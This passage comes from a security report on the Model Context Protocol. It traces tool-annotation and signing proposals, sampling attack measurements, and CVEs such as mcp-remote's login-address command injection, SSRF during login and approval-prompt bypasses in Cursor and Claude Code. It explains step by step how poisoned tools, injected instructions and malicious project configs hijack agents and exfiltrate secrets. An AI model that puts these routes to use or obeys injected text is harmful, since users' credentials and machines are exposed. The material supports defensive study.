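In their post, the maintainers describe hints as useful where trust already exists. A company that runs its own servers can let read-only tools run without a confirmation prompt, or block open-world tools once a session has read private data. But hints do not help the model resist malicious instructions, and a server can label a tool read-only even if the tool deletes files. For guarantees, the maintainers recommend network controls or sandboxing.

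Hints on a single tool also cannot show how dangerous a combination of tools is. The post borrows the software developer Simon Willison's term "lethal trifecta" for an agent that can read private data, encounters untrusted content and can send data out. An attacker can steal private data from such an agent with a single malicious calendar entry. Whether a tool that searches email is safe can therefore depend on which other servers the user has connected in that session.

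Client developers have nevertheless come to rely on hints. The guide *MCP Tool Annotations* (Nuri, 2025, updated October 2026) found that most of the clients examined let tools marked read-only skip the approval prompt. In practice, users decide to trust a server when they install it. A false `readOnlyHint` from a wrongly trusted server can therefore remove the prompt that might have exposed the server.

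A tool's read-only label can be true and still mislead. Marc Nuri works on a server for Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines. One of the server's read-only tools returns the user's Kubernetes credentials, and an agent that can also run commands could use them to make changes.

### Proposals for labels and signatures

SEP-1913, by Sam Morrow of GitHub and Robert Reichel of OpenAI, would add hints for sensitive data and untrusted output. With such hints, a client could treat a session as tainted once a tool returns text from outside, and then require approval for actions that could leak data.

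Several other proposals compete with it. The Model Context Protocol post of March 2026 lists SEP-1984, a broader set of labels for governance and user interfaces, and three proposals for single hints, `unsafeOutputHint`, `secretHint` and `trustedHint`. The maintainer Jonathan Hefner said in a comment on an early draft of what became SEP-1984 that it was unclear how a client would behave differently.

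The Model Context Protocol's *Tool Annotations Charter*, dated April 2026, adds SEP-1862, which would let a client check a tool call before making it, and SEP-2417, on model preferences for tools. The charter created an interest group, led by Morrow and Reichel, to consider the proposals together, but the group can only make recommendations. In October 2026, Nuri reported that SEP-1913 was still a draft and that the maintainers had accepted no new annotation. The four hints and their defaults are the same as in March 2025.

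Signed definitions have made even less progress within the project. The best-known proposal is the Enhanced Tool Definition Interface (ETDI). *Systematization of Knowledge* (Gaire, Gyawali and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a form of cryptographic provenance. Huang and colleagues credit Bhatt and colleagues with the idea of combining tool definitions with OAuth and access policies to counter rug pulls and "tool squatting", in which a malicious tool poses as a legitimate one.

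A digital signature and a pin protect against different changes to a tool definition. The developer signs the definition with a private key, and the client checks the signature with the matching public key. This shows who approved the text and exposes any change made by someone without the key. But in a rug pull, the attacker is often the developer, who can sign the malicious version too. To catch that, the client must also pin the definition, which means keeping a record of the version the user approved.

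Gaire and colleagues note that the package registries npm and PyPI also began with few checks, until malicious packages forced their operators to adopt stronger signing and publisher verification. MCP has not yet made similar changes. MCP's *Specification Enhancement Proposals (SEPs)* lists 36 accepted or final proposals, the newest from late April 2026, and none concerns signing or pinning tool definitions.

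### Prompts sent by servers

Sampling gave servers another way to send text to the user's model. A server that needs to summarise a document, for example, can send the client a `sampling/createMessage` request that contains a prompt. The client passes the prompt to the model and returns the answer, so the server's developer does not need an account with a model provider. Under the Model Context Protocol principles of November 2024, users "must explicitly approve" every such request and should control the actual prompt, though "must" and "should" are again in lower case.

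In January 2026, Maloyan and Namiot criticised this design in *Breaking the Protocol*, a wider analysis of the specification. They objected that a server can label its prompt as coming from the "user", and that hosts don't have to show the difference. They also objected that nothing checks the capabilities a server claims, and that output from all servers enters one context with no record of where it came from.

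They then tested 847 attack scenarios, 710 of them adapted from two existing benchmarks. The models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, all from 2024. For comparison, they gave the models equivalent tools as direct function calls, without MCP. They also tested AttestMCP, their own extension to the protocol, which adds certificates for servers' capabilities, authentication codes on messages, labels on prompts that come from servers, and user approval before data passes between servers.

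| Attack success rate | Direct calls | MCP | MCP with AttestMCP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions in retrieved data | 31.2% | 47.8% | 18.4% |
| Manipulated tool response | 28.4% | 52.1% | 14.2% |
| One server attacking through another | 19.7% | 61.3% | 8.7% |
| Sampling | – | 67.2% | 11.3% |

The abstract reports that MCP raises attack success by "23-41%". These figures are percentage points, and the range leaves out the smallest increase, 16.6 points for instructions in retrieved data. The paper's overall rates, 26.4% without MCP and 52.8% with it, are also doubtful because no single weighting of the rows produces both numbers if both tests used the same mix of attacks.

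The 8.7% success rate for attacks across servers may not reflect AttestMCP's default setting. Maloyan and Namiot write that AttestMCP by default asks the user before data moves between servers, but in their separate test of isolation, 31.7% of attacks still succeeded when the user was asked. Only a complete ban on such transfers lowered the rate to 8.7%, and it cut the share of tasks completed from 94.2% to 61.8%.

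The experiments placed malicious text in retrieved data, tool responses and sampling prompts, not tool descriptions, so they do not measure tool poisoning. The argument about sampling also has a gap, because the paper lists sampling among the capabilities a server declares, whereas the specification's schema lists it as a client capability. A client that does not support sampling has no reason to run a server's prompt.

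### The July 2026 limits on sampling

The specification restricted sampling six months later. Model Context Protocol's *Require Server requests to be associated with a Client request* (2026, SEP-2260) allows a server to ask for sampling only while it is handling a request from the client, such as a tool call. The specification had previously only recommended this, with a SHOULD. The working group behind the proposal wanted to simplify the transports and show users why a request appeared. It also expected a smaller "security surface", because the client would know why the server needed the information.

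A search of GitHub had found only one project that broke the new rule, a contrived example owned by the proposal's author. The security company Akamai nevertheless listed unsolicited server prompts among the major historical risks that the July version eliminates. An attacker can still send prompts without breaking the rule by waiting until the model calls one of the malicious server's tools.

Another July change ended separate requests from servers. A server that needs more information now answers the tool call with a result marked "input required", and the client repeats the call with that information. The Model Context Protocol proposal behind this change also had a practical aim, which was to make such exchanges cheaper for services that run on many machines. In the official Python SDK, the old method of requesting sampling fails with an error on a connection that uses the July version,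 according to the SDK's Model Context Protocol documentation.

The same version deprecated sampling. In *Deprecate Roots, Sampling, and Logging* (SEP-2577), Van Gent (2026) argued that few clients supported sampling, that it was hard to implement correctly, and that servers could call a model provider directly. In the section on security, Van Gent calls the change a "net positive" because sampling exposes users to prompt injection and data theft. Maloyan and Namiot had described this risk in January, but neither SEP-2260 nor SEP-2577 cites their paper or any disclosed flaw. No link between disclosed flaws and the deprecation has been shown, and the low adoption that Van Gent reports is reason enough to deprecate sampling.

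Sampling still works. The project's new policy requires at least twelve months between deprecation and removal, so sampling will remain in the specification until at least late July 2027. A 2026 draft of the Model Context Protocol overview no longer contains the principles on users' control over sampling.

### What a protocol could require

Many researchers doubt that any protocol can stop prompt injection. Willison argued in April 2025 that the underlying problem is that language models trust any sufficiently convincing text. The WhatsApp attack without a malicious server supports this view. Its tool descriptions were unchanged, so signatures and pins would not have detected it. Maloyan and Namiot attribute most of the attacks that still succeed despite AttestMCP to instructions in legitimately retrieved content, a problem they consider impossible to solve at the protocol level.

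A rug pull is easier to deal with, because a client can detect a changed description without interpreting the text. It can hash the description when the user approves the tool, hash it again whenever it fetches the tool list, and compare the two hashes. In Invariant Labs' first WhatsApp demonstration, this check would have flagged the new description on the second launch, but the user would still have had to read it and recognise the danger.

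The specification could make such a check mandatory. It already requires clients to inspect tool definitions for a much smaller problem. In the July 2026 version, a server can mark a tool's inputs to be copied into web request headers. If the marking breaks the formatting rules, a client using Streamable HTTP MUST remove that tool from the list, according to Model Context Protocol. The maintainers wrote this rule even though the protocol cannot force a client to obey it either.

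There is also evidence that the choice of client can affect security. Huang and colleagues tested seven clients against tool poisoning, using Claude Sonnet 4.5 in all but one, and found that security outcomes differed even among clients with the same model. Five of the seven did not check tool descriptions for suspicious content, and the specification does not require them to.

Because honest developers also revise their descriptions, pinning could prompt users for approval so often that they start clicking "Allow" without reading. It also doesn't detect when the developer of a remote server changes what a tool does without changing its description. And it would not have stopped the original addition tool, which was malicious from the start.

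These are good reasons not to present pinning as a cure for prompt injection, but they do not justify letting clients accept changed descriptions silently. A rule requiring renewed approval would close one gap with little technical work. The charter of the Model Context Protocol Security Interest Group now includes the question of whether a change to an approved tool is a versioning matter, a reason to ask the user again or a security event.

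## The November 2025 revision: hostile links, install commands and narrower permissions

Poisoned tool descriptions target the model, but a malicious server can also attack the client software during login, before the model has read anything. On 9 July 2025, three weeks after the June version was released, the software company JFrog disclosed such a flaw, CVE-2025-6514, in *Critical RCE Vulnerability in mcp-remote* (2025). The flaw let a remote MCP server run commands on the computer of anyone who connected to it.

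### A login address that ran as a command

For some time, hosts such as Claude Desktop, Cursor and Windsurf could only use servers that they launched themselves over stdio. The program mcp-remote worked around this by acting as a local server that passes the host's messages on to a server on the web. It is not an official SDK, but guides from Cloudflare and Auth0 told developers to use it.

The attack worked as follows:

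1. The user adds the malicious server's address to the host's settings, and the host starts mcp-remote.
2. The server refuses the first request, so mcp-remote begins a login and fetches the login metadata.
3. The metadata should contain the address of a login page. The malicious server puts a specially crafted address there.
4. The login code, which comes from the official TypeScript SDK, checks that the text has the form of an address but not that it leads to a web page.
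5. A library that normally opens the user's browser receives the address. On Windows, it does this through the command-line program PowerShell, which runs part of the address as a command.

On Windows, JFrog's researchers could run any command. On macOS and Linux, they could start programs but had little control over the programs' inputs. Even if the server was not malicious, an attacker on the same local network could intercept an unencrypted connection and insert the crafted address.

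JFrog found the mcp-remote flaw and assigned its CVE number. OSV's *CVE-2025-6514* (2025) lists the severity as 9.6 out of 10. GitHub's advisory, copied in GCVE's *GHSA-6xpm-ggf7-wc3p* (2025), lists 0.0.5 as the first affected version and 0.1.16 as the fixed one. Glen Maddern, the main maintainer, fixed the flaw. On the day of publication, the official record, MITRE's *OS command injection in mcp-remote when connecting to untrusted MCP servers* (2025), listed no known exploitation.

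Other clients had the same weakness. In *From MCP to Shell*, the security company Veria Labs describes using a malicious login address to run code through Claude Code and Google's Gemini CLI. Obsidian Security's *From well-known to Well-Pwned* adds Visual Studio Code, Windsurf, Cherry Studio and the MCP Inspector to the affected products. Several independent teams made the same mistake, which suggests a common rule would have helped.

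The November 2025 login rules of the Model Context Protocol require every authorization server to use HTTPS, which encrypts web connections. A malicious server won't comply, so the rule protects only clients that check the server's address before opening it.

### Five additions to a guidance page

The project put most of its advice about such checks on its Security Best Practices page. In June 2025, according to Glama's copy, the page covered only the confused deputy problem, token passthrough and stolen sessions. The November changelog has a single line about the page, recording that the maintainers updated it.

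Even the page filed under June 2025 now contains the later text, so the table gives only the earliest date by which each section is known to have existed.

| Section added after June 2025 | Danger it describes | On the page by |
|---|---|---|
| Local server compromise | An install command or a local server harms the user's machine | November 2025 |
| Scope minimization | A stolen token opens far more than its owner needed | November 2025 |
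| Server-side request forgery | A client contacts internal addresses for an attacker | April 2026 |
| Authorization URL validation | A login address runs as code | August 2026 |
| stdio proxies | An attacker takes over a local service that launches servers | August 2026 |

Auth0's account of the November release refers to the page for the new rules on local servers, and the November login rules link to the section on scopes. Bastion's *MCP Security Best Practices*, which was online by April 2026, describes six attack vectors, including request forgery. By August the page had eight sections, so the last two in the table were probably added last.

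If so, the rule that deals most directly with CVE-2025-6514 came long after the November release. Under the current Model Context Protocol guidance, clients MUST accept only login addresses that begin with `https`, or with `http` for a service on the user's own machine during development. They also MUST NOT open an address through a shell, a program such as PowerShell that interprets text as commands. The second rule is more important here because JFrog also started a program from an address that began with `http`, so checking the first few letters would not have been enough.

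The page cites no CVE, but the rule is probably linked to the disclosures by JFrog and Veria Labs. It came after them, fixes the same flaw and even mentions PowerShell.

### Showing the full install command

Some hosts let users add an MCP server by clicking an install button on a web page. For a local server, the link behind the button contains a command for the host to run. In older versions of Visual Studio Code, that command started as soon as the user clicked, according to Den Delimarsky's den.dev post *Visual Studio Code And The MCP Installation Prompt*. The post's example is a command that starts a supposed MCP server and gives it access to the user's folder of SSH keys. Microsoft then added a dialog to the editor that shows the command and asks for approval.

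On 22 July 2025 Delimarsky proposed requiring such a dialog everywhere. Under SEP-1024, *MCP Client Security Requirements for Local Server Installation* (Delimarsky, 2025), a client with one-click installation MUST show the exact command with all its arguments, warn that it may be dangerous and wait for the user to approve it. The client must not shorten the command. A few months earlier, Invariant Labs had shown with its attack on WhatsApp how easily an attacker can push the harmful part of a text out of view.

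Delimarsky acknowledged that users may approve a malicious command despite the warning, and that skilled attackers can make one look legitimate. Many install commands do little more than name a package to download, and the dialog cannot show what that package's code does. Delimarsky wrote in the post that Windows has had signed programs since the 1990s, but users still click through the warnings about unsigned ones. He expected the biggest gain from sandboxing, which limits the files and network connections a program can reach. The guidance page recommends it with a SHOULD.

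SEP-1024 appeared 13 days after JFrog's disclosure, but it addresses a different flaw. A user installing mcp-remote through the new dialog would have seen the name of a well-known program and a web address, which is what they meant to run. The malicious text arrived later, in the server's reply. The proposal cites no CVE, so any link to CVE-2025-6514 is unproven. It is probably linked to the weakness in Visual Studio Code, because it fixes the same problem in other clients and mentions that Visual Studio Code had already addressed it.

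### Requests to internal addresses

A login address can do harm even if the client never passes it to a shell. During login, the client fetches several documents from addresses that the MCP server supplies. An attacker can exploit this through server-side request forgery (SSRF). The attacker supplies an address that they can't reach directly, and the client sends a request there on their behalf. The target may be a database inside a company network or a cloud provider's metadata service, which gives credentials to programs running on the provider's machines.

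Elliot Belt, a security tester whose real name is Felix Billières, demonstrated this with the official Python SDK in *MCP SSRF via OAuth PRM Discovery*. Belt set up a client with only the address of a rogue MCP server. The server rejected the client's first request and gave a second address as the place to find the login information. The client promptly sent a request to a listener at that address. The request carried the version number 2025-11-25, so the SDK still behaved this way after the November release. Belt found the same pattern in the code of the TypeScript SDK.

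The SDK compared the login information with the server's address only after fetching that information. The rogue server normally doesn't see the internal service's reply, which limits the harm, but Belt noted that the reply can still end up in a client's detailed logs or error messages.

Belt proposed that clients refuse any address for this first document that is not on the MCP server's own origin. Belt wrote that this check would block every variant of the attack, but a rogue server can still pass it by hosting the first document itself and naming an internal address there as its authorization server. The client then contacts that address. The origin check cannot cover this step because legitimate MCP servers often use an authorization server on another origin.

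Belt also argued that the behaviour was a bug because the specification requires the first document to be on the same server, but the November section on finding that document does not state this requirement. Anthropic closed Belt's report as a duplicate of one it was already tracking, and no fix was public when Belt published.

The guidance page covers all the addresses a client fetches during login. A client that runs on a server MUST consider the risk and take appropriate measures. Each particular measure is only a SHOULD:

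- require HTTPS for login addresses;
- block addresses reserved for private networks;
- apply the same checks wherever a redirect leads;
- send the requests through a proxy that refuses internal destinations.

According to the page, the right choice depends on the network. For example, a company may run its own login service at a private address, and a client that blocked all private addresses could not use it. Blocking also fails if an attacker's domain name resolves to a harmless address during the check and to an internal one a moment later. Developers can make the client send its request to the address it checked, or leave the filtering to the proxy.

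No one has shown that a disclosure led to this section of the page. Someone reported the flaw before Belt did, but the date of that report is not public. The page cites RFC 9728, the 2025 standard for the first document, which already recommended blocking internal addresses.

The advice also leaves out MCP servers whose tools fetch web pages. If a user or malicious text gets the model to request an internal address, the server makes the request. An Internet-Draft submitted to the IETF, the internet standards body, collects public reports of this problem in one of the project's own example servers and in Microsoft's browser-automation server.

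### References inside a tool's schema

The July 2026 version closed another route to internal addresses. Every tool comes with a schema, a formal description of the inputs it accepts, written in JSON Schema. In a schema, the keyword `$ref` points to part of the description that is stored elsewhere, either in the same document or at a web address. If a client automatically fetched every such web address, a malicious server could trigger a forged request just by listing a tool, without any login.

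The November 2025 version made the 2020-12 edition of JSON Schema the default. SEP-2106 then allowed tools to use any keyword from that edition, according to the protocol's July 2026 changelog. The same change introduced the rule against fetching external references. It also limits the resources a client spends on schemas that combine many alternatives, because a malicious server could otherwise send one that takes an enormous amount of computation to check.

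The maintainers added the protection in the same step that made schemas more powerful. The changelog lists no disclosed flaw, and no link to one has been shown. The protection seems to have come from ordinary design review, in which someone asks what a new feature would let an attacker do.

### Permissions in steps

SEP-835 concerns the damage an attacker can do with a stolen access token. The guidance page describes a client that, at the first login, requests every scope, or permission, a server offers. An attacker who finds the resulting token in a log can then read all files, query all databases and use administrative functions.

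The November login rules let a client ask for less at first. Ana's assistant and Docs MCP, the document server from the earlier example, would proceed like this:

1. Docs MCP refuses the first request and names the scope `files:read`. The client asks for that scope, and Ana approves it.
2. Later, Ana asks the assistant to rename a report. Docs MCP refuses with the code 403 and names the scopes that renaming requires.
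3. The client sends Ana back to the login service. If she agrees, it repeats the request with a new token.

The new token may replace the old one, so the rules recommend that Docs MCP name both `files:read` and `files:write` in the second step. Otherwise the client could gain permission to rename files but lose permission to read them. A server may also include related scopes that Ana will probably need soon, to save her another prompt.

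Someone who steals the first token can read Ana's files but not change them. This protection weakens as she works, because each new token keeps the old permissions and adds more. After a long session, her token may grant nearly as much access as one that covered everything from the start.

Most of the procedure is recommended rather than required. A server SHOULD name the scopes it needs when it first refuses a request. If it doesn't, the client SHOULD request every scope in the server's published list, because a general-purpose client can't interpret individual scopes. That list is supposed to contain only the scopes needed for basic use. If a developer publishes the full catalogue instead, a common mistake according to the guidance page, the client ends up with the broad token that SEP-835 was meant to avoid.

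The procedure also does little against a malicious server, because clients MUST treat the scopes named in the server's refusal as authoritative for the current request. The fake Spotify server from the review of PR 284 could still request access to Google Drive, and the user would have to notice the mismatch on Google's consent page.

No disclosed flaw has been shown to have prompted SEP-835. Neither the changelog nor the login rules cite one as a reason for it, and the stolen token on the guidance page is hypothetical.

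### Secrets on a web page

Docs MCP also needs its own token for Files API, but the June rules included no standard way to ask Ana for that second login. Barbettini and Dawson (2025) proposed one in *URL Mode Elicitation for secure out-of-band interactions* on 22 July, the same day as SEP-1024. Their proposal became SEP-1036.

The June version already had elicitation, a feature that lets a server request information from the user. The client shows a form and sends the answer back to the server. This is fine for a GitHub username, but a password typed into the form passes through the client. Barbettini and Dawson warned that without an alternative, servers would use these forms to request API keys.

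In the new URL mode, the server sends a web address and a short explanation. The client shows Ana the domain and asks whether to open it. If she agrees, her browser opens the page and she logs in to Files API there. Docs MCP gets its token, while the client receives only Ana's agreement to open the page. Payments can work the same way, so client developers don't have to meet the card industry's security standards.

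The proposal rejected the simpler idea of letting the client log in to Files API and hand the token to Docs MCP, because that would be token passthrough again.

Because the procedure starts in the client and finishes in the browser, an attacker could start it from their own account at Docs MCP and send Ana the resulting link. If she logs in, Docs MCP might store her token under the attacker's account. Servers must therefore verify that the person who finishes in the browser is the one who started. Square's consent page was vulnerable because it lacked a similar check. Obsidian Security reported that flaw in July or August, but the proposal does not mention it.

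URL mode also gives malicious servers an official way to send users to a web page, only weeks after CVE-2025-6514 had shown the harm a link from a server can do. Barbettini and Dawson allow only HTTPS addresses and require the user's consent before the client opens one. They also keep links out of ordinary forms, so that a client can refuse to make any address in a form clickable. A convincing phishing page on an HTTPS site would still get through unless the user recognised the wrong domain.

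The reasons given for SEP-1036 are the ban on token passthrough, the discussions around PR 284 and the need to handle secrets and payments. No link to a disclosed flaw has been shown. The July 2026 version kept URL mode but removed the notification a server could send when the user had finished, so the client now repeats its original request to find out.

### Where the requirements are

SEP-1024 is a standards-track proposal with the status "Final", but the November changelog does not list it. Its requirements appear on the guidance page, while SEP-835 and SEP-1036 changed the specification itself.

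| Change | Where the rules are | Force | Link to a disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full install command (SEP-1024) | Guidance page | MUST | Probable for Visual Studio Code's silent installs; unshown for CVE-2025-6514 |
| Permissions in steps (SEP-835) | Specification | Mostly SHOULD | Unshown |
| Secrets on a web page (SEP-1036) | Specification | MUST for the message format; lower-case "must" for most safety duties in the SEP | Unshown |
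| Request forgery during login | Guidance page | MUST consider; SHOULD for each measure | Unshown |
| Login address checks | Guidance page | MUST | Probable for CVE-2025-6514 and similar flaws |
| External schema references (SEP-2106) | Specification, July 2026 | Requirement | Unshown |

A MUST on the guidance page has less authority than one in the specification. The page's introduction describes it as a complement to the login rules. The project's Security Interest Group writes and reviews the page's entries, according to the group's charter. New entries can appear between specification versions, so a client that followed the whole page in November 2025 may have been violating several of its MUSTs by the following August without any change to its code.

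Security researchers have nevertheless treated the page as binding. CVE-2026-45609, from 2026, covers a flaw in mcp-security, a library for the Java framework Spring AI, which fetched login addresses without checking them. According to CraftedSignal, the flaw affects installations that allow Dynamic Client Registration. The advisory reproduced in Vulners' *Spring AI MCP Security* calls MCP's protections against request forgery "mandatory". Considering the risk is mandatory, but a developer could do that without adopting every measure on the list. The case also reverses the usual order of events, because the project published its advice before someone used it to judge a library vulnerable.

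## Approval prompts in coding tools and chat applications since mid-2025

The rule on install commands applies when a user clicks a button to add a server. Coding assistants can also load servers from a settings file in a software project, which lists MCP servers and the command that starts each one so that everyone on the team has the same tools. A developer who downloads the project gets this file, and anyone who can edit the project can edit the commands. The main protection is the assistant's approval prompt. From July 2025 on, researchers reported prompts that covered more than the user had seen, and others that appeared after the command had run.

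### Approving a name in Cursor

Cursor asked the user about each project server once. Charikov, Zaikin and Vanunu (2025), in *CVE-2025-54136*, showed that it then remembered only the server's name. The three researchers work at the security company Check Point and called the flaw MCPoison. An attack works as follows:

1. The attacker, who can edit a shared project, adds a server called `formatter` whose command only prints a line of text.
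2. A colleague opens the project in Cursor, sees the prompt and approves the server.
3. The attacker keeps the name but replaces the command with a harmful one.
4. The next time the colleague downloads the team's changes or reopens Cursor, the new command runs without a prompt.

The command then runs again whenever the colleague opens the project. In the researchers' demonstration, it gave them remote control of the machine.

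The attacker needs either permission to edit a project in which the victim has already approved a server or some way to change files on the victim's computer. That requirement helps explain why the official record, MITRE's *Cursor's Modification of MCP Server Definitions Bypasses Manual Re-approvals* (2025), lists a severity of 7.2 out of 10, compared with 9.6 for the flaw in mcp-remote.

Check Point reported the problem on 16 July 2025, and Cursor released version 1.3 on 29 July. The release notes did not mention the flaw. When the researchers tested the new version, any change to a server's entry, even an added space, brought the prompt back. The advisory text in the CVE record lists version 1.3 as the fix, which documents the link between the disclosure and the change.

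Approval in Cursor now covers the text of the entry, but not everything the entry starts. If the command downloads the latest release of a package, the package's developer can change the program without changing the entry. Changed tool descriptions also get past this check, because the server sends them only after it starts.

Version 1.3 also fixed a flaw that let Cursor's agent add a server (CVE-2025-54135). Another security company, Aim Security, had reported it on 7 July. An attacker could hide instructions in a message that the agent read, causing the agent to propose an edit to the MCP settings file. According to Aim Security's account in SC Media, Cursor wrote the edit to disk before the user had answered, so the attacker's command ran even if the user rejected the edit. SecurityWeek gives the severity as 8.6.

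### Claude Code and the order of events

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, asks at startup whether the user trusts the current folder. *Caught in the Hook* (Donenfeld and Vanunu, 2026) describes three ways a malicious project could get around that question or exploit its wording.

The first used hooks, which are commands that Claude Code runs automatically at set points, such as to tidy the code after each edit. A project's settings file can define them. The startup dialog mentioned executing files "with your permission", so the researchers expected another question before any hook ran. But when they clicked "Yes, proceed", their test command ran immediately. Anthropic finished a clearer warning on 26 August 2025. In its advisory, reproduced in GitLab's *Claude Code Vulnerable to Arbitrary Code Execution Due to Insufficient Startup Warning* (2025), Anthropic concedes that the old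 wording may not have been clear to users.

The new dialog also warned about commands in `.mcp.json`, the file in which a project lists its MCP servers. The researchers therefore looked for a way to run those commands without consent, and found two documented settings that allowed it. `enableAllProjectMcpServers` approves every server in the file, and `enabledMcpjsonServers` approves the ones it names. Teams use these settings to save new colleagues setup work. But the project's own settings file could contain them, so a malicious project could approve its own servers. When the researchers started Claude Code in such a project, their test command opened a calculator before they had answered the trust dialog.

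Check Point reported this flaw, CVE-2025-59536, on 3 September 2025, and Anthropic fixed it on 22 September. Before the fix, Claude Code read the project's settings, started the servers they approved and showed the trust dialog at about the same time. Since the fix, it has waited for the user to accept the dialog before starting any of them. The official record, MITRE's *CVE-2025-59536* (2025), gives 1.0.111 as the first safe version and attributes the flaw to a bug in the trust dialog, without singling out MCP. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-59536* (2025) lists a severity of 8.7.

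The third flaw, CVE-2026-21852, needed no MCP server. A project's settings file could redirect Claude Code's requests from Anthropic to an attacker's address. Claude Code sent several requests before the user answered the trust dialog, and each one contained the user's API key. Donenfeld and Vanunu showed that such a key could also give access to files that the user's whole team had stored with Anthropic. They write that Claude Code now sends nothing until the user accepts the dialog. Utevsky's *TrustFall* instead says that project files can no longer change where requests are sent. Under the first description, a project could still redirect requests after the user accepts the dialog.

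Other researchers kept finding similar flaws:

- On machines with a recent version of Yarn, a tool that installs code packages, a project's Yarn plugins could run before the user accepted the dialog, according to MITRE's *CVE-2025-65099* (2025).
- Sonar's *Arbitrary code execution and Claude Code CLI* describes the same problem with a setting that names a script for fetching login keys.
- OSV's *GHSA-mmgp-wc2j-qcv7* (2026) covers a project that could put the user in a permissive mode without showing the dialog.
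- In OSV's *GHSA-q5hj-mxqh-vv77* (2026), a project could pose as a folder that the user already trusted.

Utevsky, a researcher at the security company Adversa AI, criticises Anthropic for fixing project settings one at a time instead of doing a single review of all those that let code run.

### One project in four tools

In May 2026 Utevsky compared how four command-line assistants (Claude Code, Google's Gemini CLI, Cursor CLI and GitHub's Copilot CLI) ask about a newly downloaded project that contains MCP servers.

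| Tool | Prompt mentions MCP | Prompt names each server | Preselected answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | No | No | Trust |
| Gemini CLI | Yes | Yes | Trust |
| Cursor CLI | Yes | No | Trust |
| Copilot CLI | No | No | Trust |

In all four tools, pressing Enter once started a server that the project had set up. The server then had the user's full access to the machine, including files outside the project. Adversa's technology chief, Alex Polyakov, told Help Net Security in *One keypress is all it takes to compromise four AI coding tools* that Visual Studio Code's agent mode behaves the same way but words its prompts differently.

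Gemini CLI gives users the most information, but an attacker chooses the server's name. A user who sees `linter`, the usual name for a tool that checks code for mistakes, learns little about the command behind it.

Claude Code's dialog had become less informative. The dialog introduced after the hooks report warned that `.mcp.json` could run code and let the user trust the folder while keeping its MCP servers off. Claude Code 2.1, released by early March 2026, replaced it with a "quick safety check" that asks whether the user created or trusts the project. The new dialog's statement that Claude Code can execute files "here" understates what an MCP server can do.

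Claude Code has a second prompt for project servers, according to Anthropic's security documentation. In Utevsky's attack, the user never sees it because the project's settings file already marks the server as approved. The prompt also failed because of a bug that silently enabled every server in `.mcp.json` on the first run. Claude Code Changelog's *v2.1.69* (2026), dated 5 March, lists the fix.

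Anthropic has since restricted these advance approvals for two commands, `claude mcp list` and `claude mcp get`, which connect to a project's servers to check their status. Since version 2.1.196, both commands have ignored approvals committed to the project if the user has not yet trusted the folder, according to Anthropic's settings reference from July 2026. The restriction ends when the user accepts the trust dialog, which is when Utevsky's attack begins.

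| Product | Old default | Disclosure | New default | Link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor | Approval covered a server's name | CVE-2025-54136, reported 16 July 2025 | Any change to the entry needs approval (29 July 2025) | Documented |
| Claude Code | Startup warning did not make clear that project commands would run | Hooks report, 21 July 2025 | Clearer warning (26 August 2025) | Documented |
| Claude Code | Servers approved by the project started before the user answered | CVE-2025-59536, reported 3 September 2025 | Servers wait for the answer (22 September 2025) | Documented |
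| Claude Code | Requests with the API key went out before the user answered | CVE-2026-21852, reported 28 October 2025 | Requests wait for the answer (28 December 2025) | Documented |
| Claude Code | Dialog warned about MCP and could keep servers off | None cited | General question about the folder (by March 2026) | Unshown |
| Claude Code | Status commands accepted a project's own approvals in untrusted folders | None cited | They ignore them until the user trusts the folder (by July 2026) | Unshown |

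### Sessions with nobody to ask

Many companies run coding assistants on servers that automatically test or review each proposed change to a project, with nobody present to answer a prompt. Anthropic's *How we approach security* noted in October 2025 that Claude Code skips its trust checks when it runs this way. Anthropic's current documentation specifies that Claude Code loads a project's MCP servers without asking in non-interactive runs, in programs built on Anthropic's agent SDK and in most cloud sessions.

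Utevsky tested this with Anthropic's official add-on for GitHub's automation service, which enables project servers automatically, so the attack needed only a malicious `.mcp.json`. Utevsky planted a fake secret in the test environment. Within seconds of starting, the malicious server sent it to an outside address, along with all the other environment variables. On a real system, these might include passwords for a company's cloud services. If a project runs the assistant on changes proposed by strangers, a stranger can steal these variables without anyone at the company taking any action.

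The documentation lists ways to keep servers out of such runs, such as a block list and an option to load only the servers named in the start command. These help only if someone already knows that every server loads by default. Loading only the project servers that the operator has named would break some automated jobs but would not need a prompt.

Cloud sessions have also had the opposite problem, where a server's question never reached the user. According to Anthropic's changelog, until 31 October 2026 Claude Code's cloud sessions cancelled any form an MCP server sent, and until 3 November they did not show the user requests to open a link. Both now appear as cards the user can accept or decline. The old behaviour was safe, but it made the URL mode of November 2025 useless in cloud sessions.

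### Protocol rules and product decisions

The specification has little to do with most of these differences. It governs the messages between a client and a server, whereas a project's settings file takes effect before the server has started. Its rules, and those on the project's guidance page, cover only a few of the moments at which a client might ask the user:

| Moment | Rule | Left to each vendor |
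|---|---|---|
| One-click installation | Client MUST show the full command and wait for approval (guidance page) | Design of the dialog |
| Server listed in a downloaded project | None specific to project files | Whether to ask, what to show, which answer is preselected |
| Changed command for an approved server | None | Whether approval covers the name or the command |
| Tool call | A human SHOULD be able to deny it | When to ask, and how long an approval lasts |
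| Server asks to open a web page | Client must get the user's consent | Appearance of the request |

The rule applies only to clients that offer one-click installation, so a vendor can comply with it while starting project servers after a general question about trust. One could argue that project servers should require the same dialog as one-click installation, since in both cases a stranger's command is about to run.

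Dialogs can fall short of existing rules. Utevsky mentions a later Adversa finding, DeepJack, in which a link opens Cursor's own installation dialog and the harmful part of the command scrolls out of view.

Vendors differ in how many tool calls a user can approve at once. Cursor users can permanently allow a single tool or everything from one server, according to a reply in the Cursor forum thread *Granular approval options for terminal commands and MCP tool calls*. The prompt did not yet let them choose whether an approval lasted for the session, the project or all projects. In Claude Code, a project's settings file can allow particular MCP tools, and these rules take effect once the user trusts the folder. A user may therefore see a prompt for every call to a server in one client and none for the same server in another.

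### The case for leaving the decision with the user

Adversa reported its findings to Anthropic, which declined to treat them as a vulnerability. According to Utevsky, Anthropic considers the trust dialog the security boundary for a project's whole configuration, so a user who accepts it consents to everything in the settings files, including the MCP servers. On this view, CVE-2025-59536 was a flaw because code ran before the user had answered the dialog, whereas code that runs after the user accepts is intended behaviour. Vendors gave similar answers in the 2026 dispute with OX Security over local commands.

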